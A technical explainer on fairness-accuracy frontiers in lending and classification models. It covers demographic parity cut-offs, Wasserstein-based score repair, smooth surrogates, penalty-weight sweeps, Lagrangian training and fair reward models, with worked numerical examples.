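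Wilms and Heitz's example could describe a medical treatment that can save people who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who don't. Treatment is worth 1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, so its expected benefit to a patient with probability p of being sick is 2p − 1. The provider gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so its expected gain is 1.5p − 0.5. Without a fairness requirement, it treats everyone with p above 1/3. The two groups are equally large, with an average p of 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The bias is the difference in average benefit between the groups.

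Group 1 benefits more from treatment, so one way to narrow the difference is to make group 1 worse off. When the permitted difference has shrunk to 0.18, the rule on the frontier treats those above 0.42 in group 0 and everyone in group 1, including people whom treatment will probably harm. Below 0.18, the rule stops treating the people in group 1 most likely to be sick.

The reason is that the provider's loss per unit of benefit removed is smaller when p is higher. Withholding treatment from someone with p = 0.6 raises the provider's loss by 0.4 and removes a benefit of 0.2, a ratio of 2. At p = 0.9 the loss rises by 0.85 and the benefit removed is 0.8, a ratio of about 1.06. Refusing the patients who need treatment most therefore lowers the group's average benefit with the least added loss. Under demographic parity each approval counts as 1 whatever the probability, so withdrawing the approvals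 closest to the original cut-off adds the least loss.

This seems a better argument against the fairness score than for the rule. A difference between groups shrinks just as much when the better-off group loses as when the worse-off group gains. If the score were instead the benefit to the worst-off group, which the theorem also covers, the provider would have no reason to refuse the sickest patients in group 1. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among repayers and also among defaulters. Zeng and colleagues handle that case separately.

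### The straight path to repaired scores

Now suppose the lender wants a score, such as the expected profit on a loan, and measures loss by squared error. The best predictor f* gives each applicant the average outcome among people with the same features and group. Any other predictor f increases the loss by the average of (f − f*)².

*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) measures bias in the same units, as the smallest average squared distance the scores must move to give every group the same distribution. For two groups this equals π₀π₁W₂², where W₂², the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, is the smallest average squared distance for turning one group's distribution into the other's. As with W₁, the optimal plan matches scores by rank. U denotes this bias, and U* denotes the bias of f*.

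The fully repaired predictor f₀ gives each person the average of the scores at their rank in every group, weighted by the groups' shares. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives it from the barycentre, the common distribution that the groups' scores can reach with the least added loss. If one group has scores of 0.4 and 0.8 and another of equal size has scores of 0.2 and 0.6, the repaired scores are 0.3 and 0.7 in both. Every score moves by 0.1, so the added loss is 0.1² = 0.01, which equals U* = 0.25 × 0.2².

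The two numbers are always equal. A predictor with exact parity gives every group the same distribution of scores, so replacing f* with it is one way of moving the groups to a common distribution. The added loss therefore cannot be less than U*, and f₀ adds exactly U*.

For partial repair, mix the two predictors:

f_t = t f* + (1 − t) f₀, with t between 0 and 1

Each score has moved a fraction 1 − t of the way to its repaired value, so the added loss is (1 − t)²U*. A fraction t of the distance remains, so the remaining bias is t²U*. If α = t² is the fraction of bias that remains, the added loss is (1 − √α)²U*.

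Chzhen and Schreuder prove that no predictor does better, using a version of the triangle inequality. The square roots of the added loss and of the bias behave like distances. The shortest distance from the scores of f* to a common distribution is √U*. Going by way of another predictor f cannot be shorter, so

√U* ≤ √(added loss of f) + √U(f)

If f keeps at most a fraction α of the bias, its added loss is at least (1 − √α)²U*. The mixtures achieve this bound, so they form the entire frontier.

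Minimising the penalised sum along the path means minimising (1 − t)² + ωt², which gives

√α = 1/(1 + ω)

| Bias remaining, α | Distance remaining, √α | Weight ω | Added loss, as a share of full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 87% | 0.15 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 71% | 0.41 | 8.6% |
| 25% | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 2.16 | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 81% |
| 0% | 0% | none | 100% |

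Every positive level of bias has its own penalty weight, but, as with the squared parity gap, no finite weight gives exact parity. Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise how little loss the first reductions in bias add. Removing half the bias adds less than a tenth of the loss that full repair adds. This is partly because the bias measure is squared. Halving the squared measure brings the groups' scores only 29% closer together, while halving the distance itself adds a quarter of the loss of full repair.

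W₁ also shrinks in proportion to t along this path. But the proof concerns the squared measure, so it does not rule out other scores with the same W₁ and a lower loss.

The mixtures preserve the original order within each group and the average score over all applicants. But they do not move the two groups' scores equally. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the population, its scores move nine times as far as group 0's. Chzhen and Schreuder also consider other weights, such as equal ones, which move both groups halfway, and leave the choice to people who know the application.

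### When the model may not use group membership

Both solutions use the applicant's group, which US lenders may not do. For decisions, the person-by-person method still works. The rule must treat everyone with the same predictors x alike, so the lender replaces w with its average among such people. If q is the probability that someone with predictors x belongs to group 0, and η now depends on x alone, the parity cut-off becomes

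1/2 + (μ/2)(q/π₀ − (1 − q)/π₁)

*The cost of fairness in classification* derives a cut-off of this kind, which rises with the estimated probability q of belonging to the favoured group. With equal groups and μ = 0.06, the cut-off is 0.548 for an applicant with q = 0.9 and 0.464 for one with q = 0.2. Two members of group 1 can face different cut-offs because one resembles members of group 0. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such person-specific corrections to several protected attributes at once.

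How much the restriction raises the loss depends on how well the predictors identify the group. In the example with two cut-offs, the groups are equal in size, and probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. If the predictors give no information about the group beyond the probability itself, the groups are equally likely between 0.2 and 0.8, and the cut-off there stays at 0.5. Everyone above 0.8 is in group 0 and everyone below 0.2 is in group 1, so only changing the decisions for these people can narrow the gap.

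Exact parity then requires μ = 0.4. The rule rejects people with an 80% to 90% chance of repaying and approves people with a 10% to 20% chance. The error rate is 37.5%, compared with 30% when the rule may use group membership.

Scores raise a further difficulty, because the repaired score depends on an applicant's rank within their own group. Franks and Miroshnikov describe a remedy called projection, which averages the repaired scores an applicant would get in each group, weighted by the probability of belonging to it:

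f̃(x) = Σ f₀(x, k) P(G = k | x)

The lender can then mix f̃ with the original model, as before, but Franks and Miroshnikov acknowledge that the resulting models are no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The models may also fail to reach parity. In the same population, using the probabilities as scores, full repair lowers every score in group 0 by 0.1 and raises every score in group 1 by 0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.8, where both groups are equally likely, the two changes cancel, so projection leaves the scores unchanged.

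| Scores | Uses group membership | W₁ | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor | No | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fully repaired | Yes | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Repaired, then projected | No | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Best with exact parity | No | 0 | 0.0400 |

Projection removes only a quarter of the bias. To reach exact parity without using group membership, the lender has to lower scores above 0.8 by 0.4 and raise scores below 0.2 by 0.4, which adds four times as much loss as full repair. An applicant whose score was 0.85 ends up at 0.45, far below an applicant whose score stays at 0.75.

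Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the general case of the last row of the table, for two groups and exact parity. The best score depends on the ordinary prediction and on the same quantity that shifts the cut-off for decisions, q/π₀ − (1 − q)/π₁. Unlike repaired scores, it has no explicit formula. They also prove that some reordering within groups is unavoidable if the best predictor is biased and no one's group can be determined with certainty from the features. They worry that a correction meant to help a protected group could disadvantage its highly qualified members.

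Barring the model from using group membership can also prevent one set of scores from serving every cost structure. When the model may use the group, a lender can apply any cut-off c to the fully repaired scores and get the most accurate exact-parity decisions for a break-even probability of c. Divol and Gaucher show that, without the group, this works only if the best decisions are nested, meaning that the lender never accepts someone at a higher c whom it would reject at a lower one. They give examples in which this condition fails.

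Real predictors usually reveal more about group membership than those in my population, so the loss from barring its use may be smaller. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that trains logistic regressions to improve accuracy and reduce the parity gap without using the protected attribute. On US census data, at a gap of about 0.05, the groups' approval rates differed at the same estimated probability. The pattern resembled a separate cut-off for each group, but with gradual transitions instead of sharp ones.

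The algorithm's frontier was clearly worse than one that Wilms and Heitz built from explicit group cut-offs. This gap does not measure the effect of leaving out the attribute, because the algorithm already did worse at the most accurate point, where both groups should have the same cut-off and knowing the group gives no advantage.

A model that reconstructs group cut-offs from other predictors complies with a ban on using the attribute as an input, but it still treats people according to their probable group. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment. They object that the model can base predictions on facts that are unrelated to the outcome and only help to identify the group. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should regard such a model as discriminatory if it regards explicit group cut-offs as discriminatory.

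## Computing the frontier by training models

The exact formulas require every applicant's true probability of repaying. A real lender has only past records, so it has to look for the frontier by training models. Most training uses gradient descent, which computes the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter and moves the parameters a small step downhill. This works for cross-entropy but not for the parity gap, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. If each group has 1,000 applicants, a tiny change in θ usually changes no decisions, so the gap stays the same. Occasionally an applicant crosses the cut-off and the gap jumps by 0.001. Adding ω times the gap to the loss would therefore not change the steps of gradient descent.

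### Smoothing the approval count

Franks and Miroshnikov replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(s(f_θ(x) − t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number s sets the steepness. With s = 20, the value in their experiments, an applicant whose score is 0.1 above the cut-off counts as 0.88 of an approval, and one whose score is 0.1 below it counts as 0.12. Averaging these values within each group gives smoothed approval rates, and their difference g_s(t) changes gradually with θ. The threshold-averaged estimator then averages a function h of this difference over T cut-offs:

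B̂(θ) = (1/T) Σ h(g_s(t_j))

Choosing h(z) = |z| approximates W₁. Franks and Miroshnikov trained with h(z) = z² and cut-offs 1/129 apart. A lender that knows which cut-offs the business is likely to use can give them more weight or draw cut-offs at random from that range. A steeper sigmoid needs a finer grid, because the error from using separate cut-offs grows with s times the spacing.

The smoothed rate is also the approval rate the lender would expect if it added random noise to every score before applying the cut-off. When s = 20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Noise blurs the difference between two distributions, so smoothing can reduce the measured W₁ but never increase it. For scores of 0.4 and 0.6 in one group and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, W₁ is 0.2 and the smoothed version is about 0.19.

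The energy-distance estimator needs no smoothing when all cut-offs count equally. Twice the average squared gap over all cut-offs equals

2 E|S₀ − S₁| − E|S₀ − S₀′| − E|S₁ − S₁′|

where E denotes an average, S₀ and S₀′ are scores drawn independently from group 0, and S₁ and S₁′ are drawn from group 1. Take scores of 0.4 and 0.8 in group 0 and 0.2 and 0.6 in group 1. The average distance between the groups is 0.3 and the average distance within each is 0.2, counting pairs of a score with itself, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. Counting approvals gives the same number, since the gap is 0.5 over two-fifths of the cut-offs and 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. The formula uses distances between scores instead of counts, so it has useful slopes. The price is the number of comparisons. With 1,024 applicants from each group there are about a million pairs between the groups alone, while the threshold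 estimator evaluates about 264,000 sigmoids.

W₁ itself also has useful gradients if computed by matching scores of equal rank. Jiang and colleagues used it to train logistic regressions, but the gradient depends on the matching, which changes as the scores change.

### Surrogates that are too loose

Earlier methods often replaced the decision with a simpler surrogate, the applicant's signed distance from the cut-off. The difference between the groups' average distances is linear in the scores, so for a linear model it gives a convex constraint. The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues is one example. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still have a large parity gap.

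Suppose each group has four applicants. In group 0, three are 0.1 above the cut-off and one is 0.3 below. In group 1, three are 0.1 below and one is 0.3 above. Both groups have an average signed distance of zero from the cut-off, so the linear surrogate measures no bias, but the lender approves 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1.

| Measure | Reported gap |
|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid, s = 1 | 0.00 |
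| Sigmoid, s = 20 | 0.32 |
| Sigmoid, s = 50 | 0.49 |
| Actual decisions | 0.50 |

Adding the same amount to every score shifts both averages equally, so the linear surrogate does not change, but the decisions can change a great deal. Raising every score by 0.2 reduces the actual gap to 0.25, and raising every score by 0.4 closes the gap because everyone is approved. Lohaus and colleagues therefore describe the linear surrogate as oblivious to the model's intercept.

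They also found that the linear surrogate hardly constrains flexible models. On census data, tightening the limit on the surrogate had no effect on the parity gap when there was little regularisation to keep the model simple. A flexible model can equalise the average scores by moving a few people's scores a long way, which changes few decisions. A related method by Wu and colleagues limits the gap from both sides, with a convex surrogate for the upper limit and a concave one for the lower limit. On the illustrative dataset of Lohaus and colleagues, no model satisfied both limits if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less. A gap cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the method guaranteed nothing on that dataset.

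Lohaus and colleagues propose keeping a convex surrogate without relying on its value to measure the true gap. They add λ times a signed surrogate to the loss, so that changing λ moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other, and search for a λ at which it favours neither. They prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ under certain conditions, including a strongly convex training problem. If the model then favours group 0 at one λ and group 1 at another, some value between them gives exact parity.

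### What a tight surrogate guarantees

A steep surrogate stays close to the real decisions but is not convex. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives a condition under which a small surrogate gap ensures a small real one. The surrogate must lie between 0 and 1, and each applicant's surrogate value must be within γ of either 0 or 1. By their theorem, if the surrogate gap is at most ε, the real gap is at most ε + γ.

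The correct bound is slightly larger. In the example with four applicants per group and s = 50, ε is 0.490 and γ is 0.0067, which would limit the real gap to 0.497, but it is 0.5. To find the right bound, let the approval rates be p₀ and p₁, with group 0 favoured by D = p₀ − p₁. The surrogate can understate group 0's rate only through people it approves, by at most γp₀, and overstate group 1's rate only through people it rejects, by at most γ(1 − p₁). Adding the two errors gives

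D ≤ ε + γ(1 + D), so D ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ)

In the example, this bound is exactly 0.5. The correction hardly matters when γ is small. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it raises the limit from 0.06 to 0.0606.

The condition on γ is a bigger limitation. It concerns the trained model, so the lender can check it only after training, when it can also compute the real gap directly. A single applicant at the cut-off breaks the condition, because their surrogate value is 0.5. Even with s = 50, everyone within 0.06 of the cut-off has a surrogate value more than 0.05 from both 0 and 1. The failure is gradual, however, and if 2% of each group falls in this band, the limit rises by only about 0.02. The linear surrogate has no comparable guarantee, because its values are unbounded.

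Khatti and colleagues tested two surrogates, a sigmoid and a smoothed linear ramp from 0 to 1, by constraining the ratio of the groups' approval rates. Models trained with the unscaled sigmoid fell well short of the required ratio. When either surrogate was made 50 times steeper, the achieved ratio closely matched the required one.

A drawback of a steep surrogate is that applicants far from the cut-off have almost no influence on the next step of gradient descent. With s = 50, the surrogate's slope is 12.5 at the cut-off but only 0.002 at a distance of 0.2. Khatti and colleagues did not find that this made training harder. Averaging over many cut-offs should reduce this problem, since every applicant's score is then close to one of them.

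### Sweeping the penalty weight

With a smooth bias measure, standard software can minimise L + ωB. Franks and Miroshnikov's algorithm traces the frontier as follows:

1. Choose a grid of weights. Theirs is ω_j = Cj/(20 − j) for j from 0 to 20. The finite weights run from 0 to 19C, and the last, which is infinite, corresponds to minimising bias alone. C is usually either 1 or the ratio of loss to bias in the original model, which makes the two terms equal at the start when ω = C.
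2. For each weight, start from whichever earlier model has the lowest penalised sum under the new weight. The algorithm stores loss and bias separately, so it can rescore old models without retraining them.
3. Draw one batch of 1,024 records to estimate the loss, and separate batches of 1,024 from each group to estimate the bias.
4. Compute the gradient of L + ωB on these batches and move θ against it, with a learning rate of 0.01. Repeat for 20 rounds of batches, called epochs, and store the model from each.
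5. Measure the bias and loss of every stored model on test data.
6. Compute the convex envelope of these points and discard the models that are not on the frontier.

Separate batches matter when one group is small. In Franks and Miroshnikov's bank-marketing dataset, only 2,261 of 41,188 people belong to the protected age group, so a random batch of 1,024 would include about 56 of them. An estimate of their approval rate from that batch would be too noisy to guide training. Khatti and colleagues prove that drawing a fixed number of people from each group gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the signed surrogate gap. Separate batches also let the lender use different people for the two estimates, which helps if the lender knows the outcomes of some borrowers and the group membership of others.

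A simple estimate of the squared gap is too high on average, so it needs a further correction. Even if both groups have an approval rate of 50%, the rates in batches of 1,024 from each will typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. Positive and negative differences cancel over many batches, but their squares do not. Franks and Miroshnikov use an unbiased version of the estimator.

When every minimisation is exact, raising the penalty weight ω cannot raise the bias. In practice, Khatti and colleagues found that raising ω sometimes increased the unfairness measure on a law-school dataset. They attribute this to the training problem becoming harder as ω grows.

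The sixth step, taking the convex envelope, can remove the best model found within a lender's fixed budget. A model inside a dent of the frontier does not minimise the penalised sum for any weight, but gradient descent can still pass through it on the way to another model. The sweep stores up to 420 models, and some of the intermediate ones may lie in such dents, where the envelope excludes them. Keeping every undominated model avoids the problem and requires no more training.

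### Adjusting a trained model

Many lenders use gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. Each tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions. The model's score jumps whenever an applicant's answer changes, so gradient descent cannot adjust the questions. Retraining the trees for every penalty weight would also take a lot of computation on a large dataset.

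Franks and Miroshnikov leave the trained model f* as it is and learn a correction to its output:

f_θ(x) = f*(x) − θ·w(x)

Here w(x) is a list of fixed functions of the predictors, the first of which is the constant 1, and θ contains one coefficient for each function. For a model that predicts repayment, the correction applies to the log-odds, and a sigmoid then converts the result to a probability. The functions in w may jump as x changes, but f_θ is linear in θ, so gradient descent works. The lender can compute f*(x) and w(x) once for each applicant and reuse them throughout the sweep.

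They propose three choices for w. The simplest is the predictors themselves or polynomials in them. The second is the outputs of the individual trees, so a coefficient θ_k multiplies tree k's contribution by 1 − θ_k. A thousand coefficients could easily overfit, so in their experiments they combine the tree outputs into 40 principal components, the weighted sums that capture most of the variation. The third choice is Shapley values, which divide an applicant's score among the predictors.

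These corrections avoid part of the non-convexity that makes the penalised problem hard. Cross-entropy is convex in the log-odds, and the log-odds are linear in θ, so the loss is convex in θ and only the bias term can create several local minima. The families of corrections also differ in how far they can reduce bias. Setting all the Shapley coefficients to 1 cancels every predictor's contribution and leaves a constant score, which has no bias. A correction that is linear in the predictors can cancel a linear model completely but may be unable to cancel an ensemble of trees.

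The method needs group membership during training but not when the lender scores an applicant, which suits US lending law. US lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Many explanation methods are linear in the model, so the explanation of f_θ is the explanation of f* minus θ times the explanations of the correction functions. Once the lender has computed these explanations, it can explain any model on the frontier with a weighted sum.

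With many coefficients, the correction can fit chance patterns in the recorded outcomes. Franks and Miroshnikov therefore also try a loss that compares the new scores with the original model's scores instead of with the outcomes. The correction then cannot fit noise in the outcomes directly, but it also cannot repair the original model's errors, because any departure from f* increases the loss.

### Searching without gradients

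An earlier method, from *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*, changes the inputs of a trained model instead of its output. In its simplest form it pulls a predictor t towards a fixed point t*:

T(t) = t* + (t − t*)/a

When a = 1, the predictor is unchanged, and as a grows, all applicants look more alike on it. The lender transforms only the predictors that contribute most to W₁, then recalibrates the scores with an increasing function so that they still match the outcomes.

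More compression does not always reduce bias, because predictors that favour one group can partly offset predictors that favour the other. In a simulated example, compressing two predictors that favoured the unprotected group initially reduced the bias. With further compression, the remaining predictors dominated and the bias rose again, now in favour of the protected group.

The transformed inputs pass through the trees, so the output jumps as *a* changes. The method therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients or smooth surrogate. It fits a statistical model to the objective values computed so far and uses that model to choose the next setting to try. In the simulated example, Miroshnikov and colleagues first evaluated 400 random settings, reused them for all 21 weights from 0 to 2, and added 50 search steps for each weight, for a total of 1,450 evaluations. The search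 can overfit as well, because each new setting depends on earlier results from the same data.

Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many parameters. When Franks and Miroshnikov compared it with their own method, they limited the search to five of the twelve predictors on one dataset, because including all twelve gave a worse frontier. A gradient gives the best direction for all parameters at once, while a search has to find it by trial. Each trial also requires running the changed inputs through the whole ensemble again, whereas an output correction reuses stored values. The search's main remaining advantage is that it works with any bias measure, however irregular.

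### Learning the multiplier

A lender with a fixed budget b can let the training algorithm find the weight. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple method, gradient descent-ascent, which alternates between two updates:

μ ← max(0, μ + η_μ(B(θ) − b))

θ ← θ − η_θ(∇L(θ) + μ∇B(θ))

η_μ and η_θ are step sizes. If the model's bias exceeds the budget, μ rises and the next steps reduce bias more strongly. If its bias is below the budget, μ falls towards zero. Setting η_μ = 0 gives ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight.

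In the example with two cut-offs, take a budget of 0.10 and start with both cut-offs at 0.5 and μ = 0. By symmetry each cut-off moves by the same amount x, the gap is 0.25 − 2.5x, and with η_θ = 0.4 the updates become

μ ← max(0, μ + η_μ(0.15 − 2.5x))

x ← x + 0.5(μ − x)

Both x and μ should approach 0.06. How they get there depends on η_μ:

| Updates | Gap, η_μ = 0.01 | Gap, η_μ = 0.1 | Gap, η_μ = 1 |
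|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.231 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.179 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 0.138 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.100 | 0.098 |

The smallest step size is too slow. With the largest, μ overshoots because it keeps rising until the gap falls below the budget. The resulting swings in μ die out here, but they would grow with η_μ above 2.4. All the step sizes that converge lead to the same model, whereas different penalty weights lead to different models. In Ramirez and colleagues' classification task, 15 of 20 step sizes hit the target. The other five were the smallest, and they raised μ too slowly.

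The update of μ needs only the value of the bias, so the lender can use the actual parity gap to update μ and the surrogate to update θ. If the surrogate understates the gap, μ then keeps rising until the actual gap meets the budget. However, batch estimates make μ fluctuate. With 1,024 people from each group, a true gap of 0.10 could easily appear as 0.08 or 0.12. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that if μ never stops growing, the budget is often infeasible.

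### When the multiplier never settles

Descent-ascent can fail even with small steps and exact measurements. The earlier models A, B and C have biases of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, and the budget is 0.12. If the lender fully minimises L + μB before each update of μ, the minimiser is A when μ is below 0.267. A exceeds the budget, so μ rises. Above 0.267 the minimiser is C, which is under the budget, so μ falls. Training keeps alternating between A and C without ever selecting B. Over many rounds, training produces A about 47% of the time, the same share as in the lottery that met the budget on average.

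Plain descent-ascent also fails to converge on the quarter-circle frontier, where the loss is cos θ and the bias is sin θ. At the correct multiplier, the constrained optimum has the highest penalised sum, so descent steps in θ move away from it.

The squared term in the augmented Lagrangian fixes this by adding curvature around the budget. With α controlling the curvature as before, the gradient is ∇L + max(0, μ + 2α(B − b))∇B. The weight on the bias therefore responds immediately to the current excess, without waiting for μ to build up, which damps the swings. On the quarter-circle with a budget of 0.6, the second derivative at the right model is −1.25 + 1.28α, so the model becomes a local minimum once α exceeds about 0.98. Ramirez and colleagues get an equivalent effect with a PI controller, a rule from control engineering that responds to both the current and the accumulated error. Training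 with it reached the right model at every budget they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damping strength also has to be chosen, and if it is too low, the problem remains.

Fontana and colleagues train neural networks with an augmented Lagrangian and many bias limits at once, including limits for combinations such as race and gender. They update μ after each epoch by adding a multiple of the excess, as in descent-ascent. To stop the multipliers from overwhelming the loss, they raise them only if the violation has not improved for several epochs. They divide the limits among several learners that take turns updating one network. A learner working on one group's limit could undo progress on another's. To prevent this, they limit the W₁ distance that a group's score distribution can move between updates if the group already meets its limit or nearly does.

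### Reweighting the training data

The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues (2018), one of the older methods, avoids differentiating the bias. According to Fontana and colleagues, it turns fair classification into a series of cost-sensitive problems, in which some mistakes are penalised more heavily than others.

The person-by-person formula for the parity cut-offs shows why this is possible. With equal groups and μ = 0.06, each approval in group 0 adds 0.12 to the objective and each approval in group 1 subtracts 0.12. For training purposes this is the same as changing the costs of errors:

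| Mistake | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving someone who defaulted | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Rejecting someone who repaid | 0.88 | 1.12 |

With these costs, approving someone in group 0 is worthwhile only if p × 0.88 exceeds (1 − p) × 1.12, which gives the same cut-off of 0.56 as before. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, including boosted trees, can solve such a problem. The lender then measures the gap, adjusts the multiplier and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues use exponentiated gradient updates, which scale a multiplier by a factor that depends on the violation instead of adding to it.

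The method requires a full training run for each adjustment. If the classifiers alternate as A and C do, the lender must also choose randomly among several of them to meet the budget.

### Cost per frontier point

For a single budget, learning the multiplier usually takes the least compute. In Ramirez and colleagues' sparsity experiment, one such run can replace the seven fixed-weight runs. This count excludes any runs used to choose step sizes and damping.

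The advantage mostly disappears when the lender needs a whole frontier. Twenty budgets need about as many runs as twenty weights, and a sweep over weights can start each run from an earlier model. Runs with budgets can do the same if the lender lowers b in small steps and starts each run from the last values of both θ and μ. With budgets, the lender can also choose where the points fall, while a sweep over weights may leave wide gaps between neighbouring models. The model family affects the amount of computing more than the choice between budgets and weights does. Tuning 40 coefficients on stored outputs takes far less computing than training a large network or refitting a thousand trees.

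### Reward models for language models

Developers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. A common way to train a chatbot is to collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model that scores responses based on those preferences. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) limits the bias of the reward model during the reward model's training.

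For each pair of responses, the reward model computes the probability that the response people preferred is better, as a sigmoid of the difference in scores. The loss is the cross-entropy of these probabilities. For demographic parity, the bias is the difference between groups in the average probability. Groups can be defined by the user or by the people a prompt describes. A large difference means that the reward model reflects the preferences recorded for one group better than those recorded for another. Comparing every pair of p groups would take p(p − 1)/2 comparisons, so Choi and colleagues compare each group with one reference group, which takes p − 1. If two groups are each within 0.05 of the reference group, they are within 0.10 of each other.

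Choi and colleagues use a form of descent-ascent. In each round, their algorithm trains the reward model from a random start until the objective stops improving much, then raises the multipliers of the limits that the model violates, up to a maximum. After T rounds, it returns the parameters averaged over all rounds. They prove that the excess bias has three parts. The first comes from incomplete training in each round, the second shrinks as 1/√T, and the third shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving the third part takes four times as much data from that group.

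Averaging parameters is questionable for neural networks. Averaging two good networks with different parameters can produce one that performs poorly, especially if they started from different random values. Choosing one round's network at random for each prediction would be safer in theory, but the developer would have to keep all the networks.

The surrogate, the difference in average probabilities, is also not in general an upper bound on the difference in how often the model ranks pairs correctly, although Choi and colleagues describe it as one. Suppose the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.51 for every pair in one group, and 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.07 for the other half in another group. Both averages are 0.51, but the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and only half in the second. The guarantee therefore covers only average probabilities, and a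 developer who cares about correct rankings has to measure them separately.

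## What measured frontiers show

Researchers measure a frontier by training many models, computing each one's loss and bias on people outside the training data, and keeping each model that no other matches on both measures and beats on at least one. Franks and Miroshnikov did this for five methods, all of which adjust the same trained ensemble of decision trees. Three of the methods use gradients to train a correction, which is based on the predictors in additive correction, the Shapley values in Shapley rebalancing, and the trees' outputs in tree rebalancing. Predictor rescaling searches over compressed inputs without gradients, and optimal transport projection mixes the original scores with repaired and projected ones.

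| Dataset | Records | Predictors | Protected group | Best frontiers | Worst frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic datasets | 20,000 each | 5 | 10,046 | Tree rebalancing, optimal transport projection | The other three, about equal |
| Adult (income over $50,000, by gender) | 48,842 | 12 | 16,192 | Optimal transport projection, tree rebalancing | Predictor rescaling |
| Bank Marketing (opening a deposit, by age) | 41,188 | 19 | 2,261 | Optimal transport projection | Tree rebalancing |
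| COMPAS (risk rating, by race) | 6,172 | 5 | 3,175 | All similar | All similar |

The starting models had a W₁ of 0.175 and 0.134 on the synthetic datasets, 0.190 on Bank Marketing and 0.171 on COMPAS. COMPAS is a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. The models predict the tool's rating, not whether the person reoffended, so their loss measures agreement with another algorithm.

The number of adjustable coefficients explains much of the ranking. On the synthetic data, tree rebalancing has 40 coefficients besides the constant, while the three weaker methods have about one per predictor. The true log-odds there are linear in the predictors, so those three methods, which shrink a predictor, shrink its Shapley value or subtract a multiple of it, have nearly the same effect. On Adult, predictor rescaling had the fewest coefficients because its search covered only five predictors.

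The ranking of methods also depends on how performance and bias are measured. On the Adult dataset, additive correction did about as well as optimal transport projection when cross-entropy measured performance and W₁ measured bias. With AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance instead, it did only about as well as Shapley rebalancing.

### Why tree rebalancing failed on Bank Marketing

Franks and Miroshnikov used half of each dataset for training, so only about 1,130 people in the Bank Marketing training data belonged to the protected age group. They attribute tree rebalancing's poor result to overfitting. Of the methods that fit the recorded outcomes directly, tree rebalancing had the most coefficients. Optimal transport projection is also flexible, but it is fitted to repaired scores and does not use the outcomes at that stage.

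To test this explanation, they switched to the loss that leaves out the outcomes. If q is a person's original score and p the adjusted one, this loss is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This loss is zero if the score stays the same and 0.028 if it moves from 0.8 to 0.7, whatever the person did. With this loss, tree rebalancing and Shapley rebalancing improved considerably, overtook predictor rescaling and came close to optimal transport projection. Additive correction barely changed.

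Both versions used the same bias term and relied on the same small protected group, so the improvement suggests that the main problem was fitting the outcomes rather than a noisy estimate of bias. This problem probably arose because the correction reused the trees' training records. The trees' outputs already reflect some chance patterns in those records, and the developers had stopped adding trees early to limit this. A correction that enlarges some trees' contributions can resume the overfitting. Training the correction on a separate sample might also have helped. The algorithm allows this, but the experiments did not include it.

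### Penalising one measure and plotting another

The gradient methods penalised a smoothed version of the squared parity gap, averaged over cut-offs. The plots show W₁, which averages the absolute gap, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap. Ignoring the smoothing, two models can have the same penalty and still differ a great deal on the plotted measures:

| Parity gap | Average squared gap | W₁ | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
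|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every cut-off | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 at a quarter of cut-offs, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the two models have the same cross-entropy, training does not favour either, although one has half the W₁ of the other. The plotted curves may therefore lie above the best curves these families could reach. Predictor rescaling had W₁ itself in its objective, which should have helped it on the W₁ plots, so the choice of penalty probably does not explain its weak results on Adult.

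### Choosing models on the test data

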